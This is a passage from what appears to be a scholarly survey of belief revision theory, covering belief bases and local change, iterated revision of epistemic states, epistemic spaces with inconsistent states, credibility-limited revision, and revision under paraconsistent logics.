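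External revision contracts two different bases, one containing ¬q and the other ¬q ∧ s, so uniformity does not require the two contractions to match. Ana can keep the rule in one case and the day in the other. AGM revision allows this too, because a belief set that contains q also contains "q or not s", which implies ¬(¬q ∧ s) without implying q. In this case, a base makes fewer distinctions than a belief set.

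External revision has a restriction of its own. If Ana's base is B and Bruno's is B ∪ {¬q}, their bases become identical when they add ¬q, so external revision by ¬q must leave them with the same beliefs. Internal revision may leave them with different beliefs, because it contracts their different bases before adding ¬q. Neither operation is therefore a special case of the other.

### Why belief sets cannot do this

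All three operations that pass through an inconsistent state break down on belief sets, provided the logic is classical.

- **Consolidation.** The largest consistent subsets of K⊥ are all the possible worlds, and nothing in K⊥ favours those that resemble what Ana used to believe.
- **External revision.** If K contains ¬x, then K + x is K⊥. Any two agents who believe ¬x therefore have the same beliefs after revising by x, even if they agreed on nothing else.
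- **Semi-revision.** The result is K⊥! whenever the input conflicts with K, whatever the input was. Ana believes that the museum is closed and sees that it is open. Bruno believes that it is raining and sees that it is dry. Both end up with the same belief set.

Screened and credibility-limited revision avoid this problem because the agent decides whether to accept an input before adding it. The problem also disappears for belief sets closed under a paraconsistent logic, where an inconsistent set need not contain every sentence.

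### Repairing only the relevant part

Consolidation removes every conflict in the base at once, and the other operations often have to do so too. Schwind and colleagues wanted an agent who believes p, ¬p, q and r, where p, q and r are unrelated, to learn ¬q, give up q, and leave the conflict over p for later. If these four beliefs are her base, she at least keeps r. But contraction by q forces her to drop p or ¬p, because any subset containing both implies everything, including q.

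Wassermann and Hansson (1999), in *Local Change*, start from the observation that an agent holds a great many beliefs but uses only a few at a time. They define a consequence operator that consults only the part of the base relevant to a given sentence x, which they call its compartment:

1. Find the smallest subsets of the base that imply x and the smallest that imply ¬x.
2. Discard the inconsistent ones, since they would imply any sentence.
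3. Put together the sentences in the remaining subsets.

A sentence x is a local consequence of the base if it follows from the compartment around x. If x is a logical truth or a contradiction, the compartment is empty.

The operations of change stay the same, except that local consequence replaces Cn. In the example, {p, ¬p, r} does not locally imply q, because its smallest subset that implies q is {p, ¬p}, which step 2 discards. So the agent gives up q, adds ¬q, and ends up with the base {p, ¬p, r, ¬q}, as Schwind and colleagues wanted. The representation theorems also cover these local operations, because local consequence meets their conditions.

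Wassermann points out that finding the compartment takes at least as much computation as the change itself, so the method describes a more realistic agent but saves no computation. A method that needs less computation connects two sentences if they share a basic sentence, and considers only sentences within a fixed number of steps from the input. If the sentences within that distance contradict each other, every sentence still follows from them.

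*Local Diagnosis* (Wassermann 2000) uses kernel semi-revision to find faults in circuits. The base describes what each component does and assumes that all of them work, and the input is an observation that contradicts these assumptions. Kernel semi-revision removes only sentences of the form "this component works", and the removed sentences are the diagnosis. In one example, two components of a small circuit cannot both be working, so one must be faulty. Wassermann then places them in a circuit with eleven components, whose base has 33 sentences. A search outward from the observed signals finds three possibly relevant components, one of which turns out not to matter, and leaves ten sentences to check, including the observation. The diagnosis is the same as for the small circuit.

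### Does it matter how the agent writes down her beliefs?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the dependence on wording as a strength. Let p now be "the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry" and q "Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it". Abe's base is {p, q} and Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}, so they have the same belief set. When both learn ¬p, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy, and Bob concludes that she won't. This seems right, because Bob's opinion about Smith depended on what the party would do. An AGM theorist has to explain the difference by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions.

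The same dependence can also make Ana lose unrelated beliefs that she hasn't stored as separate sentences. Suppose she had stored her beliefs about the museum and the boat as {p ∧ r, p → q}. If she blames her belief about the day, she must give up p ∧ r, and so she loses her belief about the boat too. If she had stored everything as the single sentence p ∧ (p → q) ∧ r, any revision that accepts ¬q would remove that sentence and leave her with only ¬q.

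When Hansson and Wassermann presented an early version of *Local Change* at a workshop in 1998, Tom Costello asked whether it wasn't very strange to treat a conjunction differently from its two conjuncts. Wassermann answered that it depended on how one retrieves the relevant part. Bob Kowalski suggested putting all sentences into a standard form, such as clauses, and Wassermann replied that people do not represent sentences that way.

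Kowalski's proposal would fix Ana's problem, since clausal form splits p ∧ r into p and r. Abe and Bob would still differ, because Bob's p ↔ q would become the two clauses "if p then q" and "if q then p", and on learning ¬p he would still conclude ¬q. So a standard form can remove the effects of how a sentence happens to be written while keeping the distinction between what an agent believes independently and what she infers. But clausal form would also split conjunctions that an agent accepts or rejects as a whole. If she read both halves of p ∧ r in one unreliable letter, she ought to keep or reject them together, but the base does not record this.

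### What does the agent believe in the meantime?

Before Ana repairs her base, it is {p, p → q, r, ¬q}, and Cn of this set contains every sentence. The base tells her how to recover, but not what to think about the museum, the boat or the moon until then. *Local Change* offers one answer, and there are several others:

| What counts as her beliefs | Boat (r) | Museum closed (q) | Moon made of glass |
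|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that follows from the base | Believes r and ¬r | Believes q and ¬q | Believes it |
| Only the sentences in the base | Believes r | Believes ¬q | No opinion |
| Local consequences | Believes r | Believes q and ¬q | No opinion |
| Consequences of consistent parts, divided by topic | Believes r | No opinion | No opinion |
| What all three largest consistent subsets imply | Believes r | No opinion | No opinion |

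Levi's reading requires the first row, because the closure gives the agent's commitments. *A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision* confirms that theories of belief bases give the closure this role even though they allow the base to be inconsistent. Storing the contradictory sentences lets an agent get out of K⊥ later, but if she decides what is possible by consulting her commitments, she cannot decide anything until the repair is complete.

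If Ana's beliefs are only the sentences in her base, she avoids this, but she cannot draw even harmless conclusions, such as concluding from r and "anyone who owns a boat can swim" that Pedro can swim. Local consequence lets her draw that conclusion and confines the damage to the sentences involved in the conflict. She still believes both q and ¬q, but she does not believe q ∧ ¬q, because the compartment around a contradiction is empty. Her beliefs are therefore not closed under classical logic. Wassermann classifies this kind of inference as paraconsistent, so a change of logic, and not the base alone, protects her here.

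The topic-based method comes from Chopra and Parikh, and Wassermann also describes it. They divide the agent's beliefs in advance into sub-bases with separate vocabularies. The agent believes a sentence if the sub-bases that share vocabulary with it are jointly consistent and together imply it. The sub-base about the museum is inconsistent, so Ana suspends judgement about everything in it.

On the last reading, Ana believes only what follows from each of the three largest consistent subsets, so her beliefs are consistent and closed. But then the base is a record of what she has been told and used to think, and no longer a set of beliefs. Brewka's agent works in much the same way, keeping a growing list of sentences and deriving consistent beliefs from it.

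In Makinson's preface example, an author believes every statement in the book and also that one of them is false. This is a hard case for most of these proposals. The preface and all the other statements together imply the negation of any given statement, so the compartment around each statement is the whole base. Under local consequence, the author therefore believes each statement and its negation. If the preface shares its vocabulary with every chapter, Chopra and Parikh's method leaves the author with no opinion on any of the statements. The last reading also leaves every statement undecided, because each one is missing from some largest consistent subset. Only the second row gives the author the beliefs Makinson describes, and it does so by blocking all inference from them.

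## Do richer epistemic states solve the problem if the logic stays classical?

A belief base helps an agent recover from a contradiction because it records more than her belief set does. One can also record more while keeping closed belief sets, by pairing each with the agent's way of responding to new information. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) took this step in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, for a reason that had little to do with contradictions. They argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect conditional beliefs, meaning what an agent would believe if she learned something new. The postulates therefore permit unreasonable responses to a sequence of inputs.

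*A Belief Revision Framework for Revising Epistemic States with Partial Epistemic States* (Ma, Liu and Benferhat, 2015) repeats an example about two jurors in a murder trial. Both believe that A is the murderer. The first juror thinks that B is a remote possibility and that C is certainly innocent, and the second thinks the reverse. Then A produces a reliable alibi. The first juror should now suspect B, and the second should suspect C. But they had the same belief set, so a function of the belief set alone would give them the same new beliefs.

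### From belief sets to epistemic states

An epistemic state is whatever determines both what the agent believes now and how she would respond to any new input. Darwiche and Pearl leave open what it consists of. Let Ψ be a state, Bel(Ψ) its belief set, and Ψ * p the state that results from revising Ψ by p. Revision now returns a whole state, so the agent is ready for the next input. The AGM postulates become:

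| Postulate | Condition | Replaces |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | p ∈ Bel(Ψ * p) | Success |
| R2 | If Bel(Ψ) + p is consistent, then Bel(Ψ * p) = Bel(Ψ) + p | Inclusion and vacuity |
| R3 | If p is consistent, then Bel(Ψ * p) is consistent | Consistency |
| R4 | If p and q are equivalent, then Bel(Ψ * p) = Bel(Ψ * q) | Extensionality |
| R5 | Bel(Ψ * (p ∧ q)) ⊆ Bel(Ψ * p) + q | Superexpansion |
| R6 | If Bel(Ψ * p) + q is consistent, then Bel(Ψ * p) + q ⊆ Bel(Ψ * (p ∧ q)) | Subexpansion |

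The important change is in R4, which requires the same response only from agents in the same state, so the two jurors may respond differently.

Darwiche and Pearl then add four postulates about revising by two inputs in a row. Each corresponds to a condition on how the plausibility ordering changes when the agent revises by an input p.

| Postulate | Condition | Effect on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
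| C1 | If q implies p, then Bel((Ψ * p) * q) = Bel(Ψ * q) | The p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then Bel((Ψ * p) * q) = Bel(Ψ * q) | The ¬p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If p ∈ Bel(Ψ * q), then p ∈ Bel((Ψ * p) * q) | A p-world that was ahead of a ¬p-world stays ahead. |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ Bel(Ψ * q), then ¬p ∉ Bel((Ψ * p) * q) | A p-world that was at least level with a ¬p-world stays at least level. |

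Suppose Ana's ordering is the one from her spheres: situation 1 first, then 2, then 3 and 5 together, then 4. She sees the map, which shows ¬m. R1 to R6 put situation 2 at the top of her new ordering and leave the rest open. The four new postulates keep 3 and 5 level with each other and behind 2, and they keep 1, 3 and 5 ahead of 4. Only the place of 1 relative to 3 and 5 is still free. When the atlas later shows m, Ana compares only 1 and 4, so she returns to her original beliefs. Under the AGM postulates alone, she could also have ended up believing that situation 4 holds.

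Two well-known operators fill the remaining gap in opposite ways. Boutilier's natural revision moves only the most plausible ¬m-situation to the front, which gives the order 2, 1, {3, 5}, 4. Nayak's lexicographic revision puts every ¬m-situation ahead of every m-situation, which gives 2, {3, 5}, 1, 4. Suppose Ana next hears that the two men are compatriots (c, true in 1 and 3). Natural revision takes her back to situation 1, so the map has no effect on what she believes. Lexicographic revision takes her to situation 3, where the map is right and John is not from Portugal. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, describe natural revision as the most conservative operator that satisfies all the postulates and lexicographic revision as the least conservative.

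Every state discussed so far has consistent beliefs. Booth and Meyer define the agent's beliefs as whatever is true in all her most plausible worlds. In a finite language there are always some most plausible worlds, so she can never believe a contradiction, and no revision by ⊥ can succeed. They therefore accept only consistent inputs, and remark that lifting the restriction would be possible "but technically messy". So the move to epistemic states, in its usual form, excludes the absurd belief set.

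### Which states does an AGM agent need?

A postulate about all states has a definite meaning only once the set of states is specified. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez introduced epistemic spaces for this purpose in *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl's Epistemic States* (2022). An epistemic space is a set of states together with a function Bel that gives the belief set of each state. A revision operator for the space takes a state and a sentence and returns a state in the same space. The states can be plausibility orderings, ranking functions that assign each world a number, or belief sets. Using belief sets as the states gives the global reading of AGM.

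Schwind and his co-authors show that plausibility orderings are not rich enough to represent every operator Darwiche and Pearl allow. One reason is that two agents may have the same ordering today but revise differently, one naturally and the other lexicographically, so their orderings will differ after the next input. Their epistemic states therefore already differ in a way that no ordering represents.

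The 2022 definition excludes inconsistent belief sets. Sauerwald and Thimm (2024), in *The Realizability of Revision and Contraction Operators in Epistemic Spaces*, admit them and ask which spaces have any AGM revision operator at all. Write [Ψ] for the set of worlds in which everything in Bel(Ψ) is true. For a language with finitely many basic sentences, they prove that an operator satisfying R1 to R6 exists if and only if the space meets two conditions:

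1. For every possible world w, there is a state Ψ with [Ψ] = {w}.
2. For every state Ψ and every subset M of [Ψ], there is a state whose set of worlds is exactly M.

Both conditions are necessary because the result of every revision must be one of the available states. For the first condition, revising any state by the sentence true only in w gives a state whose only world is w, since R1 rules out every other world and R3 requires at least one. For the second, suppose M is not empty and Ψ is revised by a sentence true in exactly the worlds of M. That sentence is compatible with Bel(Ψ), so by R2 the worlds of the new state are exactly those in M.

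Sauerwald and Thimm prove that the two conditions are enough by building an operator from a ranking of all worlds without ties. If p is consistent with the agent's beliefs, she moves to the state with the worlds [Ψ] ∩ [p]. If p conflicts with them, she moves to a state that contains only the highest-ranked p-world. This is a maxichoice operator, so any input that conflicts with her beliefs leaves her with an opinion on everything. A space with few states may not allow a less drastic change.

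The second condition covers every subset of [Ψ], including the empty one. So a space with an AGM revision operator must contain a state with the belief set K⊥, in which the agent believes everything. The operator has to return a state for the input ⊥, and R1 allows only an inconsistent one. If the operator had to handle only consistent inputs, the same proof would work with only non-empty subsets, and the space would not need an inconsistent state.

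Sauerwald and Thimm illustrate the point with a small space. Its language has one basic sentence, say m, and its three states are belief in m, belief in ¬m, and no opinion.

| State | Revise by m | Revise by ¬m | Revise by a tautology | Revise by m ∧ ¬m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes m | Believes m | Believes ¬m | Believes m | No suitable state |
| Believes ¬m | Believes m | Believes ¬m | Believes ¬m | No suitable state |
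| No opinion | Believes m | Believes ¬m | No opinion | No suitable state |

These three states adequately represent someone's views about m. Revision works for every consistent input and fails only in the last column, where the input is inconsistent. Contraction works everywhere in this space because the agent can always move to the state with no opinion.

For contraction, by contrast, an AGM operator exists if and only if, for every state Ψ and every set of worlds that includes [Ψ], some state has exactly that set. This means the agent can always become more undecided. Revision requires an inconsistent state, one with no worlds, and every set of worlds includes the empty set. So by the two theorems, a space that allows both revision and contraction must have a state for every belief set. In the original theory, the Levi and Harper identities turn revision into contraction and back, but agents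 with a limited range of states may have one operation and lack the other.

In a second example by Sauerwald and Thimm, revision is possible but contraction is not. There are five epistemic states, one for each of the four complete opinions about whether Alice and Bob went to a party, and one in which the agent believes everything. In the four consistent states, the agent responds to information that contradicts its beliefs by ranking the worlds in this order: both went, only Alice, only Bob, neither. In the inconsistent state, the agent uses a different ranking, in which "only Bob" comes before "only Alice".

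Suppose she believes that neither went and learns that exactly one of them did. By the first ranking, she concludes that it was Alice. If she accepts a contradiction before learning this, the second ranking applies, and she concludes that it was Bob. Any agent in this space who accepts a contradiction and then learns that exactly one of them went will conclude that it was Bob, whatever she believed before. Although the space meets all the requirements for AGM revision, accepting a contradiction erases the agent's history, because the space has only one inconsistent state.

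### Two agents who believe everything

The remedy is to add a second inconsistent state, which uses the first ranking. Both states have the belief set K⊥. If an agent in each state learns that exactly one of Alice and Bob went to the party, one agent concludes that it was Bob and the other that it was Alice. Both states satisfy R1 to R6 because, as with Grove's spheres, any ordering is admissible when the belief set is K⊥.

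*Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (Sauerwald and Beierle 2022) extends this to every agent at once. It represents a state by any ranking function, which gives each world a number, with at least one world at 0, together with a mark, either "consistent" or "inconsistent". If the mark is "consistent", the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds at rank 0. If it is "inconsistent", she believes everything but still has the ranks.

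Suppose accepting a contradiction changes only the mark. Ana ranks the five situations as before. Bruno ranks them 4, 5, 3, 2, 1, from most to least plausible.

| | Ana | Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Believes she is in situation 1 | Believes he is in situation 4 |
| After accepting j ∧ ¬j | Believes everything | Believes everything |
| After then seeing the map (¬m) | Situation 2: John is from Portugal, Pedro is not his compatriot | Situation 5: John is not from Portugal, Pedro is not his compatriot |
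| Or after then hearing a tautology | Situation 1 | Situation 4 |

With a global operation on belief sets, once Ana and Bruno had both reached K⊥, they would have had to agree forever. Here each recovers the beliefs they would have had without the contradiction.

R1 to R6 permit this recovery without requiring it. They would be equally satisfied if Ana moved to the inconsistent twin of Bruno's state. But the iteration postulate C2 does require it if one extends it to contradictory inputs. C2 applies when the second input q implies the negation of the first input p. Let p be ⊥. Its negation is a tautology, which every sentence implies, so for every q

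Bel((Ψ * ⊥) * q) = Bel(Ψ * q).

Freund and Lehmann showed that no AGM operation on belief sets can satisfy this equation, but it is a sensible rule for epistemic states. After the next input, the agent believes exactly what she would have believed if she had never received the contradiction. Hansson's consistent AGM, in which revising by ⊥ changes nothing, produces the same beliefs at that point without making her beliefs inconsistent in the meantime.

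A state could in principle retain more information than this. An example is the letter containing the single sentence s ∧ m ∧ ¬m, where s is "the bus to Massaguassú runs on Sundays". R4 requires equivalent inputs, and so all contradictions, to lead to the same beliefs, but it allows the resulting states to differ. This letter could therefore raise the plausibility of the worlds in which the bus runs, and a letter with ¬s in place of s could lower it. Booth and Meyer would count this as a loophole. They note that under R4 an agent who learns p and one who learns ¬¬p may respond differently to the next input, and they require equivalent inputs to produce the same ordering. C2 also closes the loophole for contradictions, since it doesn't let them affect how the agent responds to later inputs. In my example, losing the information about the bus is a real drawback, but avoiding it would mean giving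 up a rule that is otherwise hard to fault.

An ordering can also record where an agent's information conflicts. Suppose the agent who gathered p, ¬p, q and r from many sources ignores p and ranks worlds by how many of q and r are false in them. If she then learns ¬q, the most plausible remaining worlds are the two in which r is true, one with p and one with ¬p. She believes ¬q and r, and has no opinion on p. Delgrande's method gave a similar result.

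Richer states restore the memory that an agent loses at K⊥, but they don't help her while she is there. Until the next consistent input arrives, she believes every sentence, and Levi's objection that such beliefs cannot guide her still applies. She could consult her ordering, which still puts situation 1 first, but then the ordering would serve as her belief set. Everything she acted on would be consistent, and the mark recording that she believes everything would have no effect on what she does. Friedman and Halpern objected that someone who finds every possibility utterly implausible can hardly also rank those possibilities. Sauerwald and Beierle's states meet this objection by storing the ranking and the mark separately, which makes the theory coherent but leaves it unclear what feature of the agent's mind the mark represents.

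Refining the ordering in an epistemic state Ψ does not solve the problem as long as Bel(Ψ) is closed under classical logic, because Bel(Ψ) is then either consistent or K⊥, the set of all sentences. No such state can represent someone who believes a particular contradiction and goes on reasoning about everything else. This holds however much other information the state carries. Sauerwald and Beierle show that even with two basic sentences and all of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, the ranks can encode the whole tape of a Turing machine, so repeated revision can carry out any computation.

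### Refusing inputs when some states are inconsistent

If every AGM space contains an inconsistent state, theories that let the agent refuse an input must cover that state too. In 2012 Booth, Fermé, Konieczny and Pino Pérez adapted credibility-limited revision to epistemic states. Their six postulates include relative success, which states that the agent either accepts the input or keeps her beliefs as they were, and strong consistency, which states that her beliefs after revision are always consistent. AGM revision is meant to be the special case in which the agent finds every input credible.

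*Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (Sauerwald 2024) shows that this breaks down once inconsistent beliefs are allowed. Suppose an agent in an inconsistent state receives ⊥. Whether she accepts the input or keeps her old beliefs, her beliefs will be inconsistent. Relative success allows only these two options, and strong consistency forbids both, so no credibility-limited operator exists in a space with an inconsistent state. An AGM operator always accepts ⊥, so it violates strong consistency and is never credibility-limited. By the theorem of Sauerwald and Thimm, AGM revision needs an inconsistent state, so no space admits both kinds of operator.

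Simply deleting strong consistency would let in some strange operators. Sauerwald gives one for an agent with a single basic sentence. She believes it, learns its negation, and ends up believing everything, although her beliefs and the input were both consistent. From there she recovers if she learns the sentence again, but a tautology leaves her where she is, even though it demands less of her. He therefore replaces strong consistency with two weaker postulates:

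- If the revised beliefs are inconsistent, then the old beliefs or the input were inconsistent.
- If revising by p gives consistent beliefs and p implies q, then revising by q gives consistent beliefs too.

He proves that an operator satisfies the new list exactly when it works as follows. Each state has a set of credible worlds, a plausibility ordering of those worlds, and a switch that determines whether the agent accepts contradictions. If p is true in some credible world, she adopts whatever holds in all the most plausible credible p-worlds. If p is a contradiction and the switch is on, she believes everything. In all other cases she keeps her beliefs. The switch may be on only if every world is credible, which fits the result of Hansson and colleagues that anyone who finds a contradiction credible must find everything credible.

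AGM revision is now the case where all worlds are credible and the switch is on in every state. The 2012 version is the case where every state has consistent beliefs and the switch is always off. Sauerwald reports that Grimaldi, Martinez and Rodríguez independently proposed a similar extension that uses only the first of the two postulates.

The repair gives up AGM's guarantee that a consistent input restores consistency. An inconsistent state may have no credible worlds, and Sauerwald's example includes such a state. An agent who reaches it rejects every consistent input and believes everything forever. In the same example, a single contradictory input takes her there from a consistent state with the switch on. Friedman and Halpern might accept this, since they saw no reason why such an agent should recover. To make recovery always possible, it is enough to require that each inconsistent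 state have at least one credible world. Even a tautology then restores consistency, because it is true in that world.

### Inputs that are more than sentences

So far the agent's state has become richer, but the input is still a sentence. The problem arises because a sentence can contradict itself. Several theories instead use an input that resembles a state, which also lets the agent account for the strength of the evidence.

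In 1994 Nayak proposed a method that, as Ma and colleagues describe it, revises one whole ordering by another. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2025) states the rule for orderings of worlds, which gives a unique result. The result follows the new ordering wherever it puts one world strictly ahead of another, and follows the old ordering wherever the new one has a tie.

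For example, the letter's statements j, c and ¬m cannot all be true, but we can turn the letter into an ordering by counting how many of them are true in each situation. Two are true in situations 1, 2 and 3, one in situation 5, and none in situation 4. When Ana revises her ordering 1, 2, {3, 5}, 4 by the ordering {1, 2, 3}, 5, 4, she gets 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. She keeps her beliefs, as she did under Delgrande's method, but she now finds situation 3 more plausible than 5.

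A contradictory sentence treated in this way has no effect. It is true in no world, so ranking the worlds where it is true ahead of the others leaves all worlds tied, and the old ordering breaks every tie. An ordering of a finite set of worlds always has at least one world at the top, so no input of this kind can lead to K⊥. However sharply old and new information conflict, the new ordering takes priority.

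Ma and colleagues generalise a rule from probability theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence. The input divides the worlds into cells and assigns a new strength to each cell. In the probabilistic case, if the cell p receives the new probability α, then every world w in it gets

P′(w) = α · P(w) / P(p),

so the worlds within a cell keep their proportions. In their example, one wants to know whether a researcher has booked the conference hotel (H) and has a biometric passport (B). First the director of the laboratory gives H a probability of 0.3. Then a secretary, who remembers the booking, gives it 0.9.

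| | H, B | H, not B | not H, B | not H, not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the director (H: 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| After the secretary (H: 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

The last row would be the same if the director had never spoken. When two inputs use the same cells, Ma and colleagues let the later one replace the earlier one entirely, however strong each was. In a case like this, it seems better to weigh the two reports against each other.

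In this framework, two views of the same sentence can conflict by differing only in firmness, and the agent may have to revise without changing any belief. A father is sure that his child is honest and fairly sure that the child is clever. He catches the child in a small lie and now believes in the child's honesty less firmly. Later he learns that the child has exactly one of the two qualities. Before the lie he would have concluded that the child was honest, but now he concludes that the child is clever. So an input that still ranked honesty above dishonesty has led him to stop believing that the child is honest, which C3 and C4 forbid. Ma and colleagues reasonably accept this, since those postulates were written for inputs without degrees of firmness.

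Their theory excludes outright contradictions. Every cell must contain at least one world, so ⊥ cannot be a cell. If the agent considers something impossible, the input must treat it as impossible too, which rules out evidence against her certainties. When they compare their theory with AGM, they also exclude states without consistent beliefs.

Belief algebras, the most recent of these proposals, drop the assumption that the agent can compare all worlds. A belief algebra is a relation ≫ between disjoint sets of worlds, where [p] ≫ [¬p] means that the agent finds p more believable than ¬p, and many pairs may be left unranked. Both her state and the input are belief algebras, and Meng and colleagues prove that their six postulates determine a single result. The agent keeps all of the new preferences and as many of the old ones as an upper bound allows. To find the bound, she extends both algebras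 to complete orderings, then revises the old ordering by the new one with the rule above.

If Ana sees the map, this method answers the question that Darwiche and Pearl left open. Situation 2 comes first, 3 and 5 stay level, and 1, 3 and 5 all stay ahead of 4. Her old ordering put 1 ahead of 3 and 5, but the upper bound puts it behind them, so the result contains neither preference and she has no view on how 1 compares with them. Natural and lexicographic revision each require her to have one.

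Meng and colleagues assume for simplicity that neither the agent's beliefs nor the evidence contains "conflicting information", and their definition rules it out. To accept a contradiction as evidence, Ana would have to find the empty set of worlds more believable than the set of all worlds. One rule of belief algebras puts every non-empty set above the empty set, and another forbids ranking two sets above each other. The second rule also prevents her from entering the map and the atlas as one piece of evidence, since that would put m above ¬m and ¬m above m. She has to decide between them, or leave m and ¬m unranked, before the theory can process her evidence.

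## What is left of revision if a contradiction no longer implies everything?

Beliefs closed under classical logic are either consistent or K⊥. Paraconsistent logics also allow belief sets that contain a contradiction but not every sentence. Middelburg (2011), in *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics*, calls a logic paraconsistent if at least one set of sentences implies both a sentence and its negation without implying everything. This condition is weak, since even a logic in which contradictory sentences implied every sentence but one would meet it. It therefore matters how much a given logic still lets an agent infer from inconsistent beliefs.

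### Where the proof of explosion fails

The classical proof goes from m to "m or q", and then from "m or q" and ¬m to q. Most paraconsistent logics allow the first step but not the second, called disjunctive syllogism.

First-degree entailment, a simple logic from the relevance tradition, shows how. A sentence can be true, false, both or neither. The rules for "not", "and" and "or" are the familiar ones, except that they treat truth and falsity separately:

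- ¬p is true if p is false, and false if p is true.
- "p and q" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- "p or q" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

Premises imply a conclusion if the conclusion is at least true (true, or both true and false) whenever all the premises are. Let m be both true and false, and let q be only false. Then "m or q" is at least true because m is, and ¬m is at least true because m is also false. But q is not at least true, so disjunctive syllogism fails. The classical argument works only if the truth of ¬m excludes the truth of m. The Logic of Paradox (LP) has the same rules but no value "neither", and disjunctive syllogism fails there for the same reason.

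Two other families of logics use different means to keep m and ¬m together from implying everything. In Newton da Costa's logics, the negation of a false sentence is true, but the negation of a true sentence may also be true. In Stanisław Jaśkowski's discussive logic, a sentence is accepted if it is true according to at least one participant in a discussion. If one participant holds m and another holds ¬m, both sentences are accepted, but a sentence q that nobody holds is not. In this logic, accepting two sentences does not commit anyone to accepting their conjunction, and the single sentence m ∧ ¬m still implies everything.

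Without explosion, there are many inconsistent belief sets. Let r be "Pedro owns a boat". In first-degree entailment, Cn({m, ¬m, r}) contains r but not ¬r, and Cn({m, ¬m, ¬r}) contains ¬r but not r. Neither contains "the moon is made of glass". Belief bases could also distinguish agents with these different beliefs, but Tanaka prefers to change the logic, for two reasons. First, bases rely on something other than logic, a division of beliefs into those held in their own right and the rest. Second, the methods for containing conflicts in a base look for consistent parts, which doesn't help when a single belief, such as one about the liar sentence, is inconsistent by itself. The second reason matters only to someone who wants to keep that belief, since consolidation can remove it.

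The change of logic blocks some useful inferences even for agents with no contradictory beliefs. Suppose Ana believes that it is Sunday, and that either it is not Sunday or the museum is closed. In first-degree entailment she cannot conclude that the museum is closed, because disjunctive syllogism is invalid. Stronger relevant logics, such as B and R, add a conditional that lets her draw this conclusion, but only if she believes "if it is Sunday, the museum is closed" rather than just the disjunction.

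### Why remove anything?

An AGM agent gives up m when she learns ¬m because keeping both would commit her to everything. If keeping both is harmless, she can add ¬m to what she already believes, and revision seems unnecessary.

Tanaka shows that revision reduces to expansion if one rebuilds Grove's spheres on some paraconsistent logics. For the relevant logic B, prime theories replace possible worlds. A prime theory is a set of sentences that contains whatever its members provably entail, and contains "q or r" only if it contains q or r. One of them is the trivial theory, which contains every sentence. It belongs to both [K] and [p] for any K and p, so the two always overlap. Revision by p moves outward only as far as the first sphere that overlaps [p], which is now always the innermost one, [K], so K * p = K + p.

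Tanaka works through four cases. Cω and Cₙ are da Costa's logics, and the C in their names is unrelated to the consequence operator Cn.

| Logic | Revision compared with expansion | Revision postulates that fail | Recovery for contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant logic B | The same | Consistency | Open |
| Cω | The same | Consistency | Open |
| Cₙ | Different for some inputs | Consistency | Holds |
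| Discussive logic | Different in general | Consistency and superexpansion, with subexpansion open | Open |

The strong form of the consistency postulate fails here. Under it, revision leads to belief in everything if and only if the new sentence is the negation of a logical truth. Tanaka welcomes the failure because the postulate was meant to keep agents away from inconsistent belief sets that were also trivial. Superexpansion fails in discussive logic because it concerns conjunctions, which behave unusually there.

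If revision is only expansion, though, an agent never loses a belief by learning something. Ana would keep her mistaken belief about Massaguassú no matter how many maps she looked at. Without explosion, she would not conclude that the moon is made of glass, but she would believe both that the village is in Portugal and that it isn't, which would not help her book a flight. So she still has a reason to remove one of the two beliefs, even though the logic no longer forces her to.

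Ebrahimi (2017), in *Source-Sensitive Belief Change*, accepts the collapse and works with expansion and contraction alone, using LP with an added conditional. Each input is a sentence paired with its source. Ana adds the sentence unless the source has the lowest possible reliability, and she removes a sentence only if the source that disputes it is more reliable than the sentence is entrenched. Adding ¬m and removing m are therefore separate decisions. This division is reasonable, but it leaves out the step from adding ¬m to removing m. A reliable map that shows ¬m is surely some reason to stop believing m.

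Eleven years after Tanaka's negative results, Girard and Tanaka's *Paraconsistent dynamics* (2016) still called it an open question whether a paraconsistent revision could differ from expansion. They answer yes, using dynamic epistemic logic, which treats learning as an operation on a model of what the agent considers possible.

Whether revision collapses into expansion also depends on how one writes the vacuity postulate. AGM's version makes revision equal to expansion if ¬p is not in K. Another version does so if K + p is not trivial. These conditions are equivalent in classical logic, but in a paraconsistent logic K can contain ¬p while K + p is not trivial. In that case only the second version, together with inclusion, forces the agent to add p and keep ¬p. The same thing happens in LP, where revision turns into conjunction. Someone who wants the agent to give up ¬p should therefore keep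 AGM's wording.

### Removing the negation anyway

The earliest such system, from Restall and Slaney's *Realistic Belief Revision* (1995), closes belief sets under first-degree entailment and, as Wassermann explains, leaves the revision postulates unchanged. Revision still follows the Levi identity, so Ana contracts by ¬p before she adds p, even though keeping ¬p would not have led to K⊥. If she already believes both m and ¬m and then hears m again, she resolves the conflict by giving up ¬m.

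"Consistent" now has to mean "not trivial". Suppose Ana believes m and ¬m and learns r, which is unrelated to Massaguassú. Since ¬r is not among her beliefs, vacuity requires her to add r and keep everything else, so her beliefs remain contradictory even though r is consistent. Restall and Slaney give conditions under which revision preserves consistency in the ordinary sense.

Restall and Slaney's main claim is that AGM's representation theorems never depended on consistency as much as people thought. According to Wassermann, the extent to which this is true varies across the three constructions. The theorem for epistemic entrenchment still holds, and so does the one for partial meet contraction, provided the agent may choose remainders that are not the largest. Restall and Slaney have no representation theorem for spheres made of prime theories, although Tanaka reports that the construction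 satisfies the postulates.

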